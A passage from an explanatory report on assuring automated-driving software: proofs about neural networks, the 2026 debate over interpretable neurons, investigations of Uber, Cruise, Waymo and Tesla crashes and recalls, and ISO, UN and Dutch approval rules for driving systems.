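Researchers have since applied the method to new kinds of computation, but only in small networks. Later in 2024, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues extended it to the layers that follow attention, in networks that do modular addition. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied it to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Both tasks have fewer than 15,000 possible inputs, so checking every case would have been enough. Both also have exact specifications, unlike pedestrian detection.

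One way to handle the remainder is to estimate it without proof. In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed heuristic arguments, which treat unexplained terms as independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. In the example above, this method would give an estimated total of about 0.2 and the conclusion that the network is right. The risk is that a shared cause pushes the errors in the same direction, just as it can make supposedly independent sensors fail together.

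### The argument about readable neurons

The unexplained remainder would be smaller if a network's parts were easy to understand. For years most researchers thought they weren't. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders became popular as a way to separate those concepts.

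In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was largely mistaken. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original example of superposition in 2019. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons had one main job, 7% had two related jobs and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The audits treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had put the interpretable share at 1.7%. Much of the apparent mixing turned out to be gradual growth, as in one neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

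Cammarata found that almost no neurons were interpretable in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were interpretable. Developers may therefore be able to make a network more interpretable by changing its architecture.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is an informal essay, and Cammarata warns that its percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer measurements. The team studied a model that sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short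 descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the team replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description, the simulation undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what a neuron adds to the model's answer as well as what activates it. It uses the J-lens, a method that translates activations inside a model into the words they make more likely, and tests the results by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking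 tool and the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases.

That neuron's output is clear, but we can't tell from it which of two unrelated things the model has detected. A neuron that makes a car brake could have an equally clear output and still be useless as a pedestrian detector.

Some objections concern the measurements themselves. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total, and the total is what matters to someone writing a proof. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

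testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that the results depend on the texts used, and asks for tests on nonsense, unfamiliar patterns and malicious prompts. The J-lens is also imperfect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that it averages in very noisy data from some positions in the text, and they offer an improved version.

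Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, largely accepts that neurons are clean but expects to find compression in the residual stream, the shared vector that layers read from and add their results to. If the stream holds more features than it has dimensions, the features overlap slightly and each one disturbs the others. Many small disturbances like these, with no known pattern, weakened the compact proofs.

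Other work also supports Goodfire's basic finding that neurons are useful units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) had already shown that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Cammarata's 90% figure is less well supported, and inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test it.

### Readable parts in a proof

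Readable neurons could help a verifier choose which neurons to split on. If an explanation identifies ten neurons out of 300 that decide whether the car brakes in a given type of scene, the verifier can split on those ten, which gives 1,024 cases, and put a single bound on the other 290. If the explanation is wrong, the verifier would get a loose bound and fail to prove the property, but it would not produce an invalid proof.

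But the bound on the others has to hold for every input, and the evidence for readability consists of averages. If a language model has an average loss of 2, measured in natural logarithms, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058 per token. That could come from a slight change on every token, or from a change on only one token in 100 that makes the right answer there about 330 times less probable. In a driving model, that one case might be a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

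Even if only 3% of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model uses for one token were unexplained, a proof would have to allow for more than 8,000 neurons acting together in the worst possible way. A correct description of every neuron would still cover only its behaviour on the inputs that researchers had tried. A neuron's responses to pedestrians in a million photographs are good statistical evidence, of the same kind that supports an ordinary detector.

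Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift over the past year towards monitoring models for unwanted behaviour and finding its causes, work that can be useful without being complete. Neurons have some value for this too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text without labelled examples. This usually worked less well than trained classifiers but better than keyword searches.

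Engineers who want a proof could make the third claim true by changing the network. Motzkus and Bernhard came close to doing this, though it wasn't their aim. With their autoencoder in place, the planner's scoring stage receives activations rebuilt from 256 features, so information the features omit can no longer reach it by that route. A verifier might then prove, for example, that a path into the car ahead never gets the best score while certain features exceed a certain level. In their study, adding the autoencoder lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.496, which a developer might well accept. The features would act as a designed interface added after training. They could still carry information beyond their labels, as leaky concept scores do, and engineers would have to test on real roads how often the "car ahead" features stay low when there is a car ahead.

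## Crash investigations and recalls

After a crash, investigators work backwards from the damage to what the software got wrong. How far they get depends on what the software recorded and what the company hands over. If a planner works from a list of objects, the software can log that list. In the best-documented crash of an automated car, investigators could see from the log that the categories in the list were part of the cause.

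### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The vehicle was a modified Volvo SUV with one lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and a human operator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from Uber's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

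Uber's software gave each object it tracked one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other. The label usually came with a goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to travel along that lane. The software predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no goal either, but the software could still predict from their speed that they would cross if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

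When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Vehicle's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
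| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The sensors reported no faults, and the software tracked the woman from about 107 metres away until the impact. But each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. It never labelled her a pedestrian and never predicted that she would walk across the road.

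A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would probably have given the SUV enough time to stop. It was travelling at 44.6 miles per hour and, judging from the recorded speeds, was about 48 metres from the point of impact. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, the SUV needed about 42 metres to stop.

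By 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV had only about 22 metres left in which to stop. Uber had designed the software to suppress braking for the first second of an emergency, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 miles per hour, because of a limit on how quickly braking could build up. But police found that the SUV could brake at 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking would therefore at least have made the impact much slower.

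The standard Volvo has its own emergency braking system, which could have served as a runtime validation layer. Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

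The NTSB named the human operator's distraction as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a television show, and an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The report lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors, and describes the labelling problems in its findings. Uber should have expected people to cross the road away from pedestrian crossings, because its vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators' training covered such pedestrians.

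After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. The result is weak evidence about other pedestrians, because Uber tested the software on the crash that had prompted the changes.

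The log shows when the label changed from "vehicle" to "other", but the report does not explain why the classifier kept changing its output. Investigators could trace the fault back as far as the designed interface and follow its consequences through written rules, but the cause of the wrong labels was earlier, in the classification of the sensor data.

### The wrong kind of collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, then hit her. The Cruise car stopped, started moving again and dragged her 20 feet, according to software engineer Luu's notes on the investigation. She survived with serious injuries.

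Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. The software accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman up to the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. After the impact, it failed to detect where she was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong, Carrier Management reported.

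Exponent found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. As in Tempe, the software misclassified an event, and a rule for the wrong category produced the wrong manoeuvre.

Pulling over after a scrape along the side makes sense because a car that stops in its lane may cause another crash, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. The software had been tracking the woman moments earlier, so engineers could have made that condition explicit. For instance, they could have forbidden the car to move after a collision until the software could account for every pedestrian it had been tracking nearby. Such a rule needs a record of pedestrians, which an end-to-end network may not provide.

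### Waymo's recalls

When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it files a recall report with NHTSA. Waymo owns its cars, so its recalls are mostly software updates. Waymo writes the reports, so they give its own account of each fault.

| Recall | Vehicles | Defect | Remedy | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility poles, June 2024 | 672 | Car could fail to avoid a pole or similar object | Better response to poles, and road edges added to the map | Perception and the map |
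| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Car stopped for a school bus, then set off too early | Staying stopped now takes priority over getting out of the way | Prediction combined with a rule |
| Freeway construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | Car could enter a zone and drive through at speed | Better recognition, new priorities and lower speeds | Perception, priorities or both |

The pole recall followed a collision in Phoenix on 21 May 2024, when an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over at low speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, 2024). According to Self Drive News' *Waymo's ADS Software Recall*, the conditions for the defect included a low "damage score" from the perception system and a map with no hard road edge at that point. So the car had presumably detected something but underestimated the harm of hitting it. The recall covered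 the entire fleet (WTOP, *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles*, 2024), and Waymo finished the updates by 6 June (NHTSA, 2024).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school bus defect to an interaction between two software features. Waymo's software already had a rule against obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the rule then made the car drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The cars had already stopped or were stopping for the bus, so the defect was not a failure to see it.

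The rule was safe only if certain assumptions about the predictions it received were true, and an update to a different component broke those assumptions. This is a problem for proofs that treat each component separately. Waymo's engineers found the defect in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses, and the company updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but no collisions had occurred.

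The construction-zone report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), is less precise. It lists 13 incidents. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs that, according to the report, they did not recognise, so perception seems to have been at fault. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. The report attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Misplaced priority and failed recognition need different repairs, and Waymo's update covers both. The company restricted freeway driving after the May incidents and began to resume it on 25 June.

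A fourth recall concerned flooding. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could slow down without stopping when it detected a lane that might be too deeply flooded to cross. The fault was therefore in how the car responded to a hazard it had detected. Waymo did not yet have a software remedy, but by 20 April it had updated the maps and tightened the weather restrictions for every affected car (NHTSA, 2026). Such changes to the operational design domain can reduce a risk before engineers have repaired its cause.

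### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. Because sun glare, fog and dust can impair cameras, Tesla added a degradation detection system that is supposed to warn the driver when this happens. Proofs that make assumptions about the environment need this kind of monitoring. But the system is open to a common-cause failure if it relies on the same cameras as the driving software.

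NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the preliminary stage on 18 March 2026 with nine crashes on record, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

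Losing track of a vehicle and never detecting it are different faults, and NHTSA's summary does not identify which occurred in which crash. Tesla estimated that its updated degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing camera data, which it calls "direct photon-counting", eliminates degradation from glare.

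The second stage, an engineering analysis, covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA added six more recent incidents to examine. On 2 July it sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by 12 August, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. One request concerns an internal document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us", according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned the degradation warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had done either.

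The investigation does not compare emergent and engineered perception. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with a single network, so the nine crashes do not all involve the current design. Removing radar was also a separate decision from the choice of architecture. A camera-only modular pipeline would face the same glare, and an end-to-end network can use radar.

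### A death on Interstate 80

At about 2:30 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man on Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) reported that day that the car was apparently driving itself, based on the driver's statement to the police. The driver also gave the police dash-camera footage, which showed the car travelling at about 70 miles per hour, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

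The man walked from the right shoulder towards the central barrier. According to the police's preliminary account of the video, the car braked and steered left after he entered its path, but its front right corner hit him. At least one other vehicle then hit him as he lay on the road. 凤凰网's *特斯拉美国FSD再陷致命事故* (2026) points out that the braking and steering do not prove that the software recognised the danger correctly. By early November, the police had not published the car's data or reached a conclusion about responsibility.

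A car travelling at 70 miles per hour that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 61 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in about two seconds without braking. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres, enough to get from the edge of a lane past its middle. For the car to stop in time, the software would therefore have had to start braking before the man entered the car's lane.

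It matters whether the software detected the pedestrian on the shoulder or in the neighbouring lane, and whether it predicted that he would keep walking. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether FSD, the driver or a separate emergency system applied the brakes. In the Tempe case, investigators could use the log to answer questions like these to within a fraction of a second. An attentive human driver might also have hit a man crossing a freeway in the dark, so the death alone is not evidence of a defect. The NTSB took 20 months to publish its report on Tempe, so more data from Vallejo may still appear.

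### Which failures reach the public record

Investigations and recalls can show how a system fails, but not how often. The construction-zone report lists 13 incidents without giving the number of zones that Waymo's cars handled correctly.

The cases are also highly selected. Uber's records contained 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle. Investigators published a detailed reconstruction of the fatal crash because someone died, and we can learn little from it about the software's more ordinary mistakes. Investigators also tend to find faults in quantities they can inspect, so they will give more explanations that involve labels when a system records them.

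Companies differ in what they know and what they have to report. Waymo owns every car in its fleet, so it can notice when its cars start passing school buses more often. Tesla sells its cars to the public. It told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing the update to its degradation detection system the next day.

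Human supervision also prevents some of FSD's mistakes from being recorded. Recall counts are therefore a poor way to compare the companies, since careful monitoring can lead to more recalls.

### Tracing a fault without an object list

Much of what the public does not know about Tesla's crashes has been kept secret. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data showed driver assistance was engaged when one of its cars crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man, but that the company redacted the details. In two other fatal crashes, Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company redacted the reasons for these too, and that the Dutch authority's file on its approval of FSD is sealed.

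A company can be just as secretive about a modular pipeline. According to Cruise, California said it suspended the company's driverless permits partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise later published a technical review with redactions. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the law firm behind the wider investigation had both Cruise and General Motors as clients, and that its report does not describe General Motors' internal discussions. The Tempe report is so detailed because Uber gave the NTSB comprehensive data.

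The effect of architecture is clearer if a company with an end-to-end network shares everything. Investigators would have the camera images, the network's weights and a record of its outputs. They could rerun the network on the same images, then change one thing at a time, for example by removing the glare or moving the pedestrian a metre to the left. If the car brakes only when the glare is gone, they have good evidence that glare contributed to the crash. They could also train a probe to test whether the network's activations contained the pedestrian's position three seconds before impact, but the probe wouldn't show whether the network used that information.

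These experiments could show what the network responds to, and investigators could also run them on Uber's classifier. But they would be less likely to reveal a fault as specific as a rule that discards earlier positions when a label changes. In a separate investigation opened in 2025, NHTSA counted 58 incidents in which Teslas with FSD engaged broke traffic laws, for instance by running red lights. If the software records the colour it detects for each light, investigators can check whether it read the light wrongly or ignored a correct reading. If it records only images and actions, they would have to infer this from experiments.

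Repairs differ in the same way. Waymo could describe its school bus remedy as changing which of two actions takes priority, and an engineer can check that the new priority is in the code. To correct the same behaviour in an end-to-end network, a developer would normally retrain it with more examples of stopped school buses, and would then have to test whether it now waits and whether the retraining has made it worse at something else.

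## Standards and approvals for automated driving and aviation

The main safety standard for car software requires manufacturers to document, before they sell a car, which part of the software meets each safety requirement. No major standard or regulation for automated cars appears to require engineered perception outright, but some assume a system has separate parts. The Dutch vehicle authority had to grant exemptions from such rules before it could approve Tesla's end-to-end network.

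### One requirement under four standards

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 16 metres per second (58 kilometres per hour) in rain and has to stop for a pedestrian. It covers 8 metres during a half-second delay and another 32 while braking at 4 metres per second squared on the wet road, so it has to detect the pedestrian at least 40 metres ahead.

ISO 26262, the basic safety standard for production cars, deals with faults. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in that situation, and how easily a person could still prevent the harm. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development. In a driverless car, failing to report a pedestrian would be at or near D. The fault might be a memory error that deletes the pedestrian from the object list, or a message that reaches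 the planner too late. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out that ISO 26262 requires evidence for individual software components, including written requirements, unit tests and integration tests.

A detector can also miss the pedestrian when nothing is broken, for instance because drops on the lens blur the image. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) attributes to "correct but inadequate function". Engineers look for the conditions that cause these failures, test the car in them, then improve the system or restrict its use. If heavy rain cut the detection range to 30 metres, they could limit the car to 49 kilometres per hour, the highest speed at which it would still stop within that distance.

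ISO/PAS 8800 adapts and extends both standards for components that use AI. Much of the evidence for the pedestrian in rain would concern data. Engineers would have to show that the training and test images include enough people at 40 metres in rain, with hoods and umbrellas, and that the labellers marked those who were barely visible.

UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole vehicle and does not prescribe a design. The manufacturer has to argue, for example, that the vehicle is safe around pedestrians in rain, and address the reasons that argument might be wrong. Test results for a pedestrian detector would count as evidence, and so would a long record of safe driving in rain, whatever the car's architecture.

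### Tracing the requirement to a component

ISO 26262 requires engineers to trace software safety requirements to the software's architecture, while ISO 21448 calls traceability only "desirable" (*Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance*, 2025). According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), ISO 26262 also encourages engineers to link requirements to tests.

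In a modular pipeline, the 40-metre requirement might break down into parts that include three delays, which add up to the half second in the stopping calculation.

| Part | Requirement | Evidence | In an end-to-end system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Report the pedestrian by 40 metres, within 0.2 seconds | Labelled images of people in rain | No separate part |
| Planner | Request full braking within 0.1 seconds of the report | Simulated reports | No separate part |
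| Brakes | Respond within 0.2 seconds and slow the car at 4 metres per second squared | Tests on a wet track | Unchanged |

Engineers can follow this trace in both directions. If the detector takes 0.3 seconds instead of 0.2, the car travels 1.6 metres further before it brakes, so the detector has to work at 41.6 metres. If the car hits a dummy in a rain test, engineers can check each part against its own requirement to find the one that failed.

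In an end-to-end system, one network replaces the detector and the planner. The requirement to request full braking within 0.3 seconds when a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead traces to that network, as do the requirements for red lights, cyclists and roadworks. A manufacturer could probably satisfy the wording of ISO 26262, because every requirement would have a component, but engineers could no longer use the trace to locate a fault. They also couldn't use it to decide what to retest after an update, because retraining can change any of the weights and every requirement depends on them.

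The loss is smaller than the table suggests, because even in a modular pipeline the trace stops at the detector. No identifiable part of the detector's network handles rain or a distance of 40 metres. Engineers may also have to retest parts they did not change, as Waymo found when new predictions made an old rule about school buses unsafe. UniAD falls in between, because engineers can check the objects it reports at 40 metres but not everything else its planner uses.

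ISO 26262 offers a possible way around the problem by letting engineers divide a strict requirement between two sufficiently independent elements and hold one to a higher safety level than the other. They could assign the 40-metre requirement to a runtime validation layer with its own lidar and develop the driving network to a lower safety level. The trace would then end at a component they can analyse, but only for hazards that the layer can detect.

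*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that all four standards "remain difficult to apply consistently" to complex systems that learn from data. Ghalan and colleagues write that end-to-end design becomes "awkward" when a system has to comply with standards. They say the usual response is to test the system, patch it and assemble the results into a safety case. They try to supply new evidence with their steering proof.

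### The UN rules of June 2026

International regulators have also settled on the safety case. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They apply to systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that can ask a person to take over.

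Governments added the same rules for automated driving systems to two treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN Regulations bind the countries that apply them, including EU members and Japan, and that those countries recognise each other's approvals. The other version is a template for a wider group of countries, including the United States and China, and each can choose whether to adopt it.

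Under both versions, a manufacturer must have a safety management system, which is a set of company procedures for controlling risk throughout a vehicle's life. Auditors must check this system periodically. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case and show that its simulations are credible enough to count as evidence. Authorities can audit whether the tested scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events, and each car must record safety-related data.

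As a general requirement for perception, the draft that the UN's working party approved in January requires the system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. The law firm Sidley quotes this wording in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* and notes that the rules set no quantitative performance requirements and mandate no specific technology. A figure such as 40 metres in rain would have to come from the manufacturer's safety case.

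With an end-to-end network, an authority can check detection only through the car's response, which reveals little in scenes that don't call for one.

Negotiators have been working out the details in a separate guidance document. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to list children and animals as examples of safety-relevant objects, including those underneath the vehicle. That would be relevant to crashes like Cruise's, in which the software failed to detect where a woman was after the impact. Another proposal concerns instructions from police officers and other road safety agents. The system must have strategies to detect and respond to them, but according to the same document, these could include remote human intervention or letting the officer drive. A manufacturer could therefore meet part of a perception requirement with people instead of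 software.

The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than the average driver used in most fleet statistics, but it sets no numerical threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance describes it as a general, technology-neutral comparison, and manufacturers would have to explain how they apply it. No single method would have priority.

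The choice of method can decide whether a crash counts as a failure. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. A model driver who reacts after 1 second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 17.1 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian. A model driver who reacts after 0.75 seconds needs 14.6 metres and stops in time. If the automated car hits the pedestrian, a manufacturer that assumed 1 second could classify the collision as unavoidable even for a careful driver, but one that assumed 0.75 seconds could not.

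The binding version, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's 62 parties six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) do. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected it to take effect in January 2027, which fits the notice, whereas UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given a wait of about one month. The guidance document will not be considered for adoption until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so the first applicants may have to prepare their safety cases without a final version.

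### Fixed tests and testing on the road

Earlier vehicle rules relied more on fixed tests. A tester might drive a car at a dummy on a dry track at a set speed, and the car would fail if it hit the dummy. The new rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

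A test with a pedestrian dummy doesn't require engineered perception either, since the tester observes only whether the car stops. Its advantage is that everyone knows in advance what counts as a pedestrian and as a pass. But it covers only a few scenes, and a developer can train a network on those scenes until the car passes. A safety case can cover far more, but the manufacturer decides how to define and measure the hazards, and the authority has to judge whether those decisions are reasonable.

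The EU had already moved away from fixed tests in 2022 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) analyses the regulation as a response to opacity. Eriksson builds on Burrell's three reasons why outsiders can't understand an algorithm: companies keep it secret, most people lack the technical knowledge, and a large learned model doesn't work in the way people reason. Eriksson adds a fourth reason, that some behaviour emerges only when a car interacts with an open physical environment.

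Eriksson finds that the regulation limits where the cars may drive, relies on scenario tests of the whole system's behaviour instead of tests of its components' mechanisms, and has testing continue on public roads after approval. In Eriksson's view, the approval process never resolves the uncertainty, and the public become subjects in an extended experiment.

Because approval now depends on whole-system behaviour rather than on components, an authority can approve an end-to-end network without knowing how it represents a pedestrian. This means approval doesn't establish that the network represents pedestrians at all. Engineered perception would make the model less opaque, but it wouldn't remove the further kind of opacity that Eriksson identifies. Uber's object list was readable, yet the company still failed to prepare its software for the pedestrian in Tempe. A modular car would therefore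 also need monitoring after approval.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it can be sold. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, and *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) notes that these standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems. European authorities have therefore had to examine Tesla's FSD Supervised more closely before its release than American ones did.

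The new UN rules don't apply to FSD Supervised, because a person has to watch the road. Such systems come under UN Regulation No. 171, on driver control assistance. According to the regulation's introduction, published by the EU on EUR-Lex, these systems assist drivers but never replace them, so drivers remain responsible for controlling the car.

FSD Supervised did not fully fit that regulation. EU law allows authorities to approve technology that conflicts with existing requirements if the applicant shows that it is at least as safe. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issued a provisional approval on this basis on 10 April 2026.

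Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, describes how the system departs from current rules. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel outside motorways, and the car can adapt its speed to other traffic when the speed limit is uncertain. The approval also includes exemptions because the law doesn't fully apply to an end-to-end system, which works as a single unit rather than as separate functions. These exemptions show that European law was written for systems with some division into parts, although it did not specify how the parts should perceive the road. Traficom doesn't identify the provisions from which the system is exempt.

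RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an examination that lasted more than 18 months and included over 1,000 test runs. RDW spent more than 3,000 hours testing the system on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres that test vehicles had driven in Europe with FSD Supervised with data from recent Teslas without it. RDW checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

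This is a substantial examination, but RDW doesn't report how many runs involved pedestrians in rain or how often the car failed. Even 1,000 independent runs of that scenario without a failure would only show, at 95% confidence, that the car fails in fewer than about one in 330 runs. RDW also reports that nearly 40,000 cars drove some 24 million kilometres in the first two months without "any relevant incidents". At the death rate RAND uses, average human drivers would have an 85% chance of covering that distance without a death.

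### The driver as part of the approved system

Tesla's test results apply to a car with a person watching the road. Traficom calls the driver's monitoring and intervention "the system's primary means of risk management". In April, RDW wrote that FSD Supervised was safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitored the driver continuously and strictly. In its June explanation, RDW gave the same reason for the weaker claim that the system is "at least as safe".

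Sensors in the car check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver is repeatedly inattentive, the car warns them and eventually disables the system for a time. The perception task that matters most to the approval may therefore be monitoring the driver, which has outputs that people chose, rather than perceiving the road.

RDW judged that the network, the monitoring and an attentive driver are safe enough together. Its approval doesn't certify that the network detects a pedestrian at 40 metres in rain. If the network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the driver fails to react to 1 in 100 of those, together they miss 1 in 100,000. A better network might miss only 1 in 10,000, but if drivers came to trust it and failed to react to 1 in 10 of those, the combined rate would be the same. Rain raises the combined rate because it can hide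 the same pedestrian from both the cameras and the driver.

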